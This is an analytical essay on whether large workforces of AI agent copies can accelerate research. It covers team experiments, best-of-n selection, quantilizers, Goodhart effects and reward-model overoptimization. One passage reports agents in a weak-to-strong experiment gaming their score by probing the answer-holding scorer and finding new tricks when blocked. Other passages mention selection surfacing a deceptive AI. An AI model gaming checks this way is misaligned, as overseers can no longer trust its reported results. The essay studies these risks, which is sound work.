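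Today's agents seem to get stuck. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four agents working in parallel beat one on three of four tasks, by 21% on one of them, but then mostly stopped improving. Their average best score on that task rose by only 1.2% over the second half of their budget. Communication alone didn't prevent this. Agents made better progress when they periodically discarded their sessions and started over, and on one task a team that did this finished 15% ahead of the parallel agents.

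Running an agent 100 times as fast won't give it new ideas if it has stopped having them. A human researcher given several extra years would read, change direction or ask for advice, and the case for speed depends on copies doing the same. Discarding old work helps, which suggests that developers can fix part of the problem. Until they do, estimates that multiply the number of copies by their speed will overstate how much the copies can do.

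### How to organise the work

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 configurations, and found that the kind of task matters most. In financial analysis, where different agents can study revenue, costs and the market at the same time, teams with a coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Kim and Liu think the agents put so much effort into communicating that too little was left for planning.

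A coordinator also limited the damage from mistakes. By Kim and Liu's measure of error amplification, a team whose members never communicated was 17.2 times as likely as a single agent to let an error spread to the final result. A coordinator that checked the work reduced the figure to 4.4.

Wang and colleagues got the opposite result when they replaced the shared forum with a manager that assigned work and collected reports. On all three tasks where they tried this, teams did worse than agents working alone. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn about one another's discoveries only through it. Differences between the tasks may explain the two results. An agent adding up costs doesn't need to know what a colleague has learned about revenue, but an agent looking for a faster program benefits from hearing immediately about every trick that works.

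Anthropic compared a coordinating swarm of agents with independent agents in a search for security flaws in software. The swarm could look wherever flaws seemed most likely, and its members built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The swarm found more flaws than the independent agents, but as Park and colleagues note, it also used more tokens and searched more widely. Where both groups had searched the same code, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The task was also fairly easy for a swarm, because an agent that missed a flaw did no harm to the others' work.

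Large software projects are harder because the parts have to fit together. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, describes an attempt to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Cursor tested an old and a new design for its swarm of agents, using the same models and the same four-hour limit. In one pair of runs, the old swarm made about 68,000 changes to the code in two hours, roughly 70 times the new swarm's pace. Most of this activity came from agents interfering with one another's work. They caused more than 70,000 conflicts between changes, including 7,771 in a single file that 1,173 different agents had edited, and staff had to pause the run.

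The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Planning agents divided up the job and made sure no two of them decided the same question, neutral agents settled conflicts, and other agents split up files that had grown too large. The new swarm passed 80% of a hidden test suite by the time limit. With another combination of models, both designs eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

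Cursor was testing its own product, and rebuilding a database from a manual requires no discovery. Still, because the models stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the organisation. Trammell calls this kind of progress parallelization technology, and it means a limit on useful team size measured today may not last. The organisation also required some intelligence in the planner. In one of Cursor's cheapest and most successful arrangements, a strong model planned and a weaker one did the rest. The planner wrote only a small fraction of the text but accounted for about two-thirds of the cost.

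### Open-ended research

Research often has a less clear endpoint than a game or a database. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of agents a problem in alignment research, the field where supporters most want to use copies. Their co-author Jan Leike had described OpenAI's earlier plan for an automated alignment researcher.

The problem is how to train a strong AI model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for the future problem of people supervising machines more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap between the two models a training method recovers:

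recovered gap = (the student's score − the teacher's score) / (the student's score with correct answers − the teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student would get 80% if it had learned from correct answers. A method that gets the student to 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, or 0.75 of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings and code, recovered 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

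The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from those figures. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were adjusting known methods instead of looking for new ones. The experiment also didn't test one agent working for 800 hours, so it shows that a team of agents can do such research, but not what the extra copies added.

Wen and colleagues' experiment shows the value of starting copies in different directions. When nine agents chose their own directions, most soon converged on a few ideas. A second team, whose agents each started with a different and deliberately vague direction, improved much faster and finished with a higher score.

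The agents also gamed the score in ways that Wen and colleagues had not predicted. The scoring service held the correct answers, and the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. They worked out that they could find a correct answer by changing one prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the score went up. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random starting point, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next. On mathematics questions, agents noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. On programming questions, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, which taught them nothing about supervising a stronger model. When the researchers tried to block these tricks, the agents found others.

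For this reason, the most informative results come from data that the agents had never worked on. The best method succeeded on new sets of mathematics and programming questions. Another did well on mathematics but failed on programming. A third high-scoring method, which the team tried on a full-sized Anthropic model, improved the results by half a point, a gain small enough to be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly. Even so, 800 hours of work had produced a nearly perfect score but had not yet shown a clear benefit in practice.

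Agents had more freedom in a much larger project. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, in which 936 agents produced 936 studies over twelve weeks. The agents belonged to 35 human laboratories, whose staff chose topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents posted their work to a shared server, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. Most studies were experiments on small language models, so other agents could check them by running the code.

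The agents were careful in some ways. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported that their main hypothesis was right, a much lower share than researchers who want to be published usually report. Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with similar human papers without knowing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, they rated the agents' work about two points higher for experimental rigour and 0.39 points lower for novelty. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured system for repeating experiments.

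The difference in new ideas was much larger in continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Of 166 human papers at leading conferences, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a way of measuring results, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. A new fix that beat the best existing one appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. Part of this gap exists because conference reviewers had already rejected many weaker human papers and tend to favour new methods, while nobody had filtered the agents' work.

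The agents' studies didn't build on one another much, which is the more worrying finding for the many-copies proposal. Chains of citations were no longer than expected by chance. When the organisers showed agents one another's scores, the agents crowded around an early leader. The agents produced a lot of competent work and shared it freely, but there was little sign that results were accumulating as they did in human science from Newton to quantum mechanics.

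Checking papers was also harder than it seemed. Reviewers who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty papers, but also reported it in 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Reviews improved when an agent ran the code. One editor turned 276 criticisms into programs and tested them, and about half of the major criticisms overturned a paper's main conclusion. Many of the agents ran on the same few models and missed the same mistakes, so more reviewers of the same kind would have been of limited help.

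### Naam's case against large swarms

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that adding agents mainly lets AI solve many problems sooner and does little to help it solve harder ones. In the experiments he collects, gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

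One of his comparisons uses figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. The figures appear to come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how AI agents have changed the company's work. If tokens measured research effort and experiments measured progress, these figures would imply a duplication parameter of about 0.1. With the usual value of 3/4, a 124-fold increase in effort would make progress about 37 times as fast.

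But token use started from a low level, when people were doing nearly all the work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Even if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total work would have grown only about fourfold. A 1.6-fold increase in experiments would then imply a parameter of about one-third, which is still low but far less damning.

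Both calculations are rough estimates. The researchers whom Forethought interviewed pointed out that experiments need computing power however many agents are available to plan them. OpenAI's computing supply had also grown, so the agents may not have caused all of the increase. The calculations may also understate the agents' contribution, because agents used many of their tokens on work that a count of experiments misses, such as repairing software and monitoring training runs. One well-chosen experiment can also be worth ten poor ones. OpenAI warns that such figures are easy to measure but hard to interpret.

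More recent figures are somewhat better for the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, although researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. These gains come from better agents as well as more of them, so they can't refute Naam's argument about numbers. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for the next version.

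Naam most needs to explain the cases in which a team solved a problem its members couldn't solve alone. Park and colleagues' teams regularly finished a game that none of 64 lone agents had finished. On Wang and colleagues' proof translation task, the best of 100 lone agents scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. Sharing findings clearly let these models solve harder problems. Naam could reply that both gains came from small teams and that Wang and colleagues' large teams did worse, which is the early saturation he describes.

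The Navier–Stokes proof is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because a much better model could explain it. But Naam's longest projection extrapolates ten-million-fold, from experiments with about 100 agents to a billion agents, and no existing data can support that. He acknowledges that the data are thin and says he will revise his view as more come in.

His distinction between speed and intelligence also matters less for the many-copies proposal than for the intelligence explosion he is mainly writing about. A workforce that only did ordinary research much faster would already provide part of the proposal's intended benefit. It would fail on projects that needed an idea none of the copies could come up with, and the society of 936 agents suggests that this could happen often.

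### A test that would settle more of the question

Trammell proposes a test in which ever larger groups of agents work on one problem. It would need to use the same model throughout, which the Navier–Stokes run did not. Wang and colleagues have come closest to running this test, but they stopped at 100 agents and measured final scores. On the network task, both of their teams of 50 reached the maximum score, so the score could not have shown any benefit from adding more agents.

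Measuring how long each team takes to reach the same result would be more informative. Suppose ten agents need 100 hours. With a duplication parameter of 3/4, a team of 100 would need about 18 hours and a team of 1,000 about three. If Trammell is right that only so many researchers can work in parallel, the times would stop falling beyond some team size. The experimenters would need to try several ways of organising each team and use the best, or they might mistake the effects of poor organisation for a general limit on large teams. They could also divide the same number of tokens among a few fast agents or many slow ones, to test whether speed achieves more than numbers.

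The problem itself should require new ideas. Early evidence on training small language models, Trammell's example, is discouraging. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* found that running four agents in parallel on nanochat-autoresearch brought no gain over one. Mathematics is easier to measure because a computer can check a proof, but results there may overstate what large teams can do in other fields, where good answers are usually harder to tell from bad ones.

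OpenAI could learn a lot by repeating its experiment with 100 agents, giving them the Euler solution and the same 88 hours. This would take about a hundredth of the compute. The agents would have to use the same model from early September, because a newer one might have been trained on the proof.

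## How much selection many copies apply

How hard a workforce of copies optimizes depends on what the developer does with the results, as well as on the number of copies. A million copies can apply no selection, while ten copies working in rounds can apply more than a single contest among a million. Anyone can calculate the amount of selection for simple arrangements. The calculation matters for the argument that a workforce able to hit small targets must run into Goodhart's law, because the law applies only where people or machines select on a proxy.

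### Four ways to use the same copies

Giving each copy a different task and using all the results applies zero bits of selection, however many copies there are. But a manager who reads 1,000 reports and builds on only the ten most striking applies about 6.6 bits (log2 of 1,000/10), even without setting up a contest.

The copies can also vote by all answering the same question, and the developer takes the most common answer. Voting uses no score that could be exploited, and it applies very little selection. If 40% of copies would have given the winning answer, always returning it makes it 2.5 times as likely, which is 1.3 bits of selection, and adding voters doesn't raise that figure. But voting only helps if the right answer is the most common one. If 10% of copies find it and 30% share the same mistake, extra voters make the mistake more likely to win. The answers also have to match exactly,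 so voting works for numbers but not for research plans.

The other two arrangements select on a score. One is best-of-n. The other repeats best-of-n in rounds, with all the copies starting each new round from the winner of the last.

### The arithmetic of best-of-n

Keeping the best of n is log2(n) bits, or about 20 bits for a million copies. Researchers often use a second measure, which is how far the answers that survive have moved from the answers the model would normally give. For each surviving answer, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made it, and then average. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and for best-of-n it comes to

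distance = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The distance is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. An answer that beats a fraction u of all possible answers becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely. At the top of the ranking, u is 1 and the answer becomes n times as likely, which gives the ln n term. The winner usually falls slightly short of the top, so averaging over its possible positions subtracts (n − 1)/n, which is almost exactly one nat when n is large. For a million copies, the distance is 12.8 nats, or 18.5 bits.

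*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. In its example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 scores higher. However many samples the developer draws, 1 can't become more than twice as likely, so the distance never exceeds one bit. The formula is close when the same answer rarely appears twice, as with long pieces of research.

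These figures grow slowly, and so do the benefits. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve and the score measures it perfectly, the best of 1,000 is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a million is 4.9, so a thousand times as many copies add only 1.7 standard deviations. Beirami and colleagues also show that the attempt selected from n samples beats a fresh attempt at most n/(n + 1) of the time, a limit that is already 99.9% at 1,000 samples. Supporters of the many-copies proposal can fairly say that selecting from even a huge number of attempts is a modest amount of optimization.

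### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantilizer, a system that applies a fixed, limited amount of selection. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the things a human might do, weighted by how likely a human is to do them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A quantilizer told to cut cancer rates would be unlikely to do so by increasing some other fatal disease, even if that scored well, because people almost never try it.

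The design comes with a guarantee. The expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

Choosing from the top 10% of actions can raise the expected harm at most tenfold, because discarding the other 90% makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely. Choosing from the top 1% can raise it at most a hundredfold. This guarantee covers kinds of harm that nobody thought of, and Taylor proved that no other design with the same guarantee can achieve a higher expected score.

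Best-of-n has a matching limit. On average, the winner does at most n times the harm of a single ordinary attempt, because it is one of the n candidates and can't do more harm than all n would have done together.

Both sides of the argument can cite this result. If one answer in a billion from the human-like distribution is disastrous, the best of 1,000 answers is disastrous at most one time in a million, and the best of a million at most one time in a thousand. Going from 1,000 answers to a million only doubles the bits of selection, from 10 to 20, but it raises the maximum probability of disaster a thousandfold, because each extra bit doubles it.

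How close the actual risk comes to that limit depends on how highly the disastrous actions rank. The risk from a flaw unrelated to the score stays at one in a billion however hard the developer selects. But the risk will be close to the limit if the disastrous action is what earns the score, as when an agent loosens a power grid's safety thresholds to prevent outages.

The measured amount of selection also depends on the choice of distance. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists several distances for best-of-n. The KL divergence in the opposite direction, which measures how surprising ordinary answers would be to someone who had seen only winners, is n − 1 − ln n, or nearly a million nats for a million copies. A later note to the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* reports a 2025 proof by Cassidy Laidlaw that another measure, the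 chi-squared divergence, limits how far a proxy can overstate true value, provided the two were correlated to begin with. The ordinary KL divergence does not guarantee such a limit. For best-of-n, the chi-squared divergence is about n/2, so it grows in proportion to the number of copies, which favours the critics.

Best-of-n can only return something a copy wrote, which gives supporters a better reply than the small number of bits of selection. Marklund and colleagues compare two robots. One moves at random, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a meaningless score, and it would probably rearrange the world disastrously. Best-of-a-million on a meaningless score would return an ordinary piece of human-like work, because the choice would amount to a random pick from a harmless pool.

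That reply assumes the pool contains nothing terrible. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers the obvious way to build a quantilizer, which is to ask a language model what a good person would do, sample many times and keep the top answers. The first samples might describe the work of a biologist who could be alive today. Harder selection would produce the work of the same biologist on the best day of their life, and then perhaps that of a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. The essay concludes that such a system becomes more dangerous about as fast as it becomes more useful. Harder selection is also expensive, since each further bit of selection doubles the number of samples, and a lab might do better to spend the money on a larger model.

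One commenter replied that a quantilizer only has to be safer than a system that searches freely for a high score, not safer than the model it samples from. They were more worried that the trusted distribution might be unsafe from the start, in which case limiting selection would not help. Another commenter pointed out that the guarantee fails if the harm a single action can do is unbounded.

### Repeated rounds

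In best-of-n, a developer has to double the number of copies to gain one more bit of selection. Over repeated rounds, the bits from each round add up.

Suppose ten copies each revise a design, and the developer keeps the best revision and hands it back to all ten. Each round applies 3.3 bits of selection. Six rounds apply 20 bits, as many as best-of-a-million, but use 60 runs instead of a million. After 100 rounds and 1,000 runs, the total is 332 bits. The upper limit on harm grows tenfold each round, so after 100 rounds it is 10^100 times the original harm, which is too high to be useful. These totals are measured against what one copy would have reached after the same number of revisions without selection, and they assume that each round's revisions are as varied as the first's. If the copies run out of new ideas, later rounds add less.

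Reinforcement learning works similarly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that it moved a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did, because each step started from the model the last step produced. The distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. But the paper warns against comparing distances between methods, since reinforcement learning needed more distance both to produce the same improvement and to do the same damage. A bit of selection may therefore do less harm when it is applied over several rounds than in a single contest.

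Teams of AI agents easily start selecting in rounds. They complete a round whenever agents abandon their own work to build on a colleague's high-scoring solution. Staff did something similar in the Navier–Stokes run when they passed the most useful findings between groups. Rounds are less dangerous when each one uses a different test. A researcher who checks twenty decisions in turn also applies about twenty bits of selection, but each test accounts for at most one bit.

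### Accidents without selection

A workforce that never selects can still cause a disaster through the number of things it does. The 63% chance of at least one disaster in a million independent runs, each with a one-in-a-million risk, is what remains after subtracting the chance that they all go well:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

To get the chance down to 1%, the developer would need copies that fail only once in 100 million runs.

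On average, the million runs produce one disaster, the same number as best-of-a-million in its worst case, where the winner is certain to be disastrous. Avoiding selection therefore doesn't reduce the total risk below that worst case, but it does give the developer a million useful results instead of one for the same risk.

Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently. If they all fail in the same rare situation, and that situation has a one-in-a-million chance of arising, the developer will probably never see a failure, but if one happens, it will involve every copy. The average number of copies that fail is the same as if each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing. Whether shared or independent failures are worse depends on the work. A million bad translations are much worse than one, but a single copy that helps somebody release a dangerous virus may be enough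 to cause a disaster.

### What happens when the score is flawed

The limits on harm describe worst cases. To find out what usually happens, researchers give a model problems with known answers, use an imperfect score to choose among its attempts, and increase the number of attempts.

Gao and colleagues ran the standard early version. They let a large scoring model play the part of human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its verdicts. As they selected harder on a small model's score, the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the true gain followed

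gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the distance in nats, α measures how much selection helps at first, and β measures how quickly the score's flaws reduce that benefit. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

If a score works best at 100 samples and the formula holds beyond the tested range, selecting from a million samples would keep only about a fifth of the peak gain, and selecting from about five million would eliminate it. Larger scoring models and more training data made the score more reliable under selection. Using a more capable model to write the answers barely changed where the gain peaked, although the experiments compared only two sizes. On that evidence, keeping the copies at human level does little to prevent a bad score from causing harm when selecting among many answers.

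In newer experiments, the decline begins much earlier. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model answer test questions and used a separate model's score to choose among up to 512 attempts, which is only nine bits of selection. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 attempts. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

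They then trained another network to recognise typical answers and penalised the scores of unusual-looking ones. On the mathematics problems, accuracy at 512 attempts rose to 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty raised accuracy to 11.0%, but ignoring the score and choosing the most typical-looking answer raised it to 22.1%. They had trained this network only on answers to the mathematics problems, not on the harder tasks. When a score is this unreliable, staying close to the model's usual answers improves accuracy more than selecting by score does.

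Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain why extra samples can help for a while and then do harm. In a small contest, what matters is which kind of answer scores higher on average. In a large one, what matters is which kind produces the most extreme scores. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong ones catch up at roughly

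n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

where μc and μw are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σc and σw are their standard deviations. Say right answers score two points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1 against 1.5 for wrong answers. The turning point is then about 3,000 samples. If the gap is one point instead of two, it is about seven. A score that is only slightly worse can therefore stand far less selection.

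Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 answers for each. Right answers scored higher on average, and wrong answers' scores often varied more, so the conditions for a late decline seem to be common. Their method tries to stop sampling before the decline. It fits two bell curves to the scores as they arrive, treats the higher one as the scores of right answers, and stops at the estimated turning point. This improved accuracy where extra samples were doing harm, but not where they were still helping.

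*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) accepts that more samples make the score more likely to be wrong about the selected answer. It still defends best-of-n because people often care more about how frequently a model's answers beat a rival's than about their average quality. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but in dangerous research one terrible answer can outweigh many narrow wins.

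A developer can make a score sturdier by collecting more human judgements, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how much true improvement a score can support when it is trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers:

improvement grows as √min(ln M, K)

K is the maximum distance, in nats, that selection is allowed to cover. Once K passes roughly ln M, further selection stops helping and may do harm. Researchers trained scoring models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers. The best true improvement closely followed the predicted curve, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest model.

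In this theory, a lab must square its number of comparisons to double the distance over which selection is useful. A lab with 100,000 comparisons would need ten billion. The lab could add copies far more easily than comparisons, so the number of copies will tend to grow faster than the human judgement used to score their work. The lab could have copies do the judging, but they might make the same mistakes as the copies they judge.

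The worst case is a score that is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies scores with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve would predict. For example, if one in 10,000 of a model's answers gets a score that is a million points too high, making such answers ten times as common raises the average score by 900 points. This change moves the model only about 0.001 nats from where it started and need not improve its work.

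Best-of-n can have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors in the score are independent of true quality and have a much heavier tail, the average quality of answers above a required score falls back to that of a random draw as the requirement rises. If the errors are independent but light-tailed, stricter selection raises average quality instead, and keeps raising it if quality has no upper limit.

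The two scoring models they examined looked light-tailed. They also searched for text strings that would fool one of the models, and the best ones scored only modestly higher and were extraordinarily unlikely. Using such a string 1% of the time would have moved a model as far as best-of-n does with 1.7 million samples, and raised its average score by less than 0.03. But they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and they warn that future scores could have heavy-tailed errors. Scores for a program's speed can already have such errors, as METR found when a model's program seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

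### When the check is exact

Goodhart's law applies only when there is a gap between the measure and the goal. If a verifier accepts only right answers, there is no gap, and a developer can apply as much selection as computing power allows.

A proof checker is the clearest example. If one attempt in 100,000 produces a correct proof, a million attempts have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of all failing. The wrong attempts do no damage because the checker rejects them. Yano and colleagues show that the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts when the check is exact, but only as a power of that number when an imperfect model gives bell-curve scores, even if right answers eventually win.

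A pass-or-fail check also applies no more selection than the task requires. Once a proof is valid, the copies get no reward for making it more extreme. A developer who accepts any passing proof is in effect running a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of attempts that pass.

The check still covers only what somebody wrote into it. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but if a definition is wrong, a large contest will probably find the trivial proof that the mistake allows. People can deal with this by reading the statement carefully, which takes much less time than reading the proof. Programs are riskier than proofs, which do nothing until somebody uses them, because a program that passes every test may also do something that nobody tested for.

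This explains why the Navier–Stokes run could select hard on an important result without anyone having to trust the agents. It also makes that run a poor guide to the rest of research, because nobody has an exact check for whether a drug will help patients over thirty years, or whether an alignment method will work on a model that doesn't exist yet. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the agents reached a nearly perfect score without a clear benefit on a full-sized model.

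Some of such research can be checked exactly. Copies could prove that software meets a formal specification, or supply the mathematics behind a safety argument. But someone still has to write specifications that capture what people want, and that work can't be checked exactly.

### Keeping selection weak

The table compares ways to use a million runs of equal length. The last column gives the largest possible increase in expected harm per result over one ordinary run.

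| Arrangement | Results | Selection per result | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different task for each run | 1,000,000 | none | no increase |
| 1,000 votes on each question | 1,000 | 1.3 bits, if 40% of copies agree | 2.5 times |
| A random pick from the best 10 of 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.6 bits | 100 times |
| The best of 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 bits | 1,000 times |
| The best of a million | 1 | 20 bits | 1,000,000 times |
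| 100 rounds of best-of-ten | 1,000 | 332 bits | no useful limit |

Giving each copy a separate task applies the least selection and produces the most results, but most are ordinary. The lab also gets the rare excellent ones and has to recognise them without making the results compete with each other. It can do this by setting a fixed standard and using every result that meets it.

Giving one copy more time also avoids a contest. The copy will still discard many of its own drafts, and its judgement of them is a proxy too. But a person given the same time would do the same, so if the copy thinks like a person, the outcome stays within the human-like distribution for a project of that length. The drawback is that the project depends on one line of thought, and today's agents often get stuck.

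When a lab needs better than ordinary work, picking at random from the best ten of 1,000 attempts is a precaution that lowers the expected score only a little. If scores follow a bell curve, the chosen attempt averages about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the highest-scoring attempt, and the limit on harm is ten times tighter. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a similar compromise called soft best-of-n, which makes higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen but doesn't always choose the top one. Ordinary best-of-n is better when the score is accurate, but the soft version can be better when it isn't. A lab would have to know roughly how inaccurate its score is to choose the right amount of softening.

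Repeated rounds are the hardest to give up because research builds on earlier successes. A lab can make them safer by collecting new human judgements and retraining the score between stages. Gao and colleagues estimate that for reinforcement learning, splitting the same total distance d into k stages raises the final true score by β × d × ln(k), where β again measures how quickly the flaws take over. Their estimate assumes that each new score is as good as the first. The extra stages don't remove the losses from random error, and they take people's time. If copies working at 100 times human speed finish a stage in an hour and reviewers need a week to judge the results, the copies will spend more than 99% of their time waiting.

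## Whether each copy stays human-like

Measurements of selection use a model's normal output as the baseline, so they leave out any selection that happened during training. If training has already moved the model away from human behaviour, a lab can give every copy a separate task, hold no contests between copies, and still have a heavily selected workforce. The safety argument therefore depends on how developers train the model, and the way they train today's research models puts it in doubt.

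### Selection before any copy runs

In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate an enormous amount of human text by predicting the next token. Developers then teach the resulting base model to follow instructions and train it further with reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, the reward usually depends only on whether the final answer passes an automatic check, not on the reasoning that the model writes out first.

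Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives what this kind of training would produce if it worked perfectly:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the probability of each success relative to each failure by about 22,000. A successful trick that the starting model used once in a million attempts would then appear in about 2% of attempts, even with only one copy running.

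*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measures how much probability existing models assign to about 26 million responses that 208,021 people gave in psychology experiments. Base models predicted the responses better than their further-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average decline was small, at 0.14 standard deviations for models trained to reason, but it is growing. For instruction-trained models in Alibaba's Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in a recent one, even though the base models were getting better at predicting people.

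Reasoning experiments showed some of the largest losses, perhaps because training replaces human shortcuts and biases with correct answers. Some of this change is useful, since a copy that avoids a common fallacy is a better researcher, though less human-like. The loss is also not inevitable, because a model that researchers trained further on human responses became better at predicting people, even in experiments it had never seen.

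### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the dispute with tests that gave models many attempts at each problem. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that training had mostly made existing solutions more common.

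Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found much the same in 20 publicly released models. Most of their gains came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more consistently. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that seemed to be in this group, only 3.5% still qualified when Yang rechecked them. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) matched reinforcement learning on single attempts without any training, by changing how answers are sampled from the base model.

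Other experiments did find new abilities. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a puzzle language in which they could check every step. Solving the hardest puzzles one rule at a time took more text than the model was allowed to write. The pretrained model failed all of these puzzles even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved them within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into a single valid step. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model went from never solving a family of puzzles in 128 attempts to solving all of them.

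The difficulty of the training problems may explain the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems of that size but added no new ability there. When reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, the models also improved on problems with 15 to 20. The gains vanished when the training problems were far too hard.

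Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce. They gave models a few worked solutions to problems just beyond the models' reach, then applied reinforcement learning. The share of problems the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it about the same.

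Neither side's findings show that the copies would be safe. If training raises the frequency of a solution from once in 1,000 attempts to half of them, it has applied about nine bits of selection, even if the base model already had the ability. If training does create new methods, it will do so mainly on problems at the edge of a model's ability, which is where transformative research lies. The combined steps in the puzzle experiment were all valid, but a step that combines several others leaves people fewer points at which to check the reasoning.

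### Small changes with large effects

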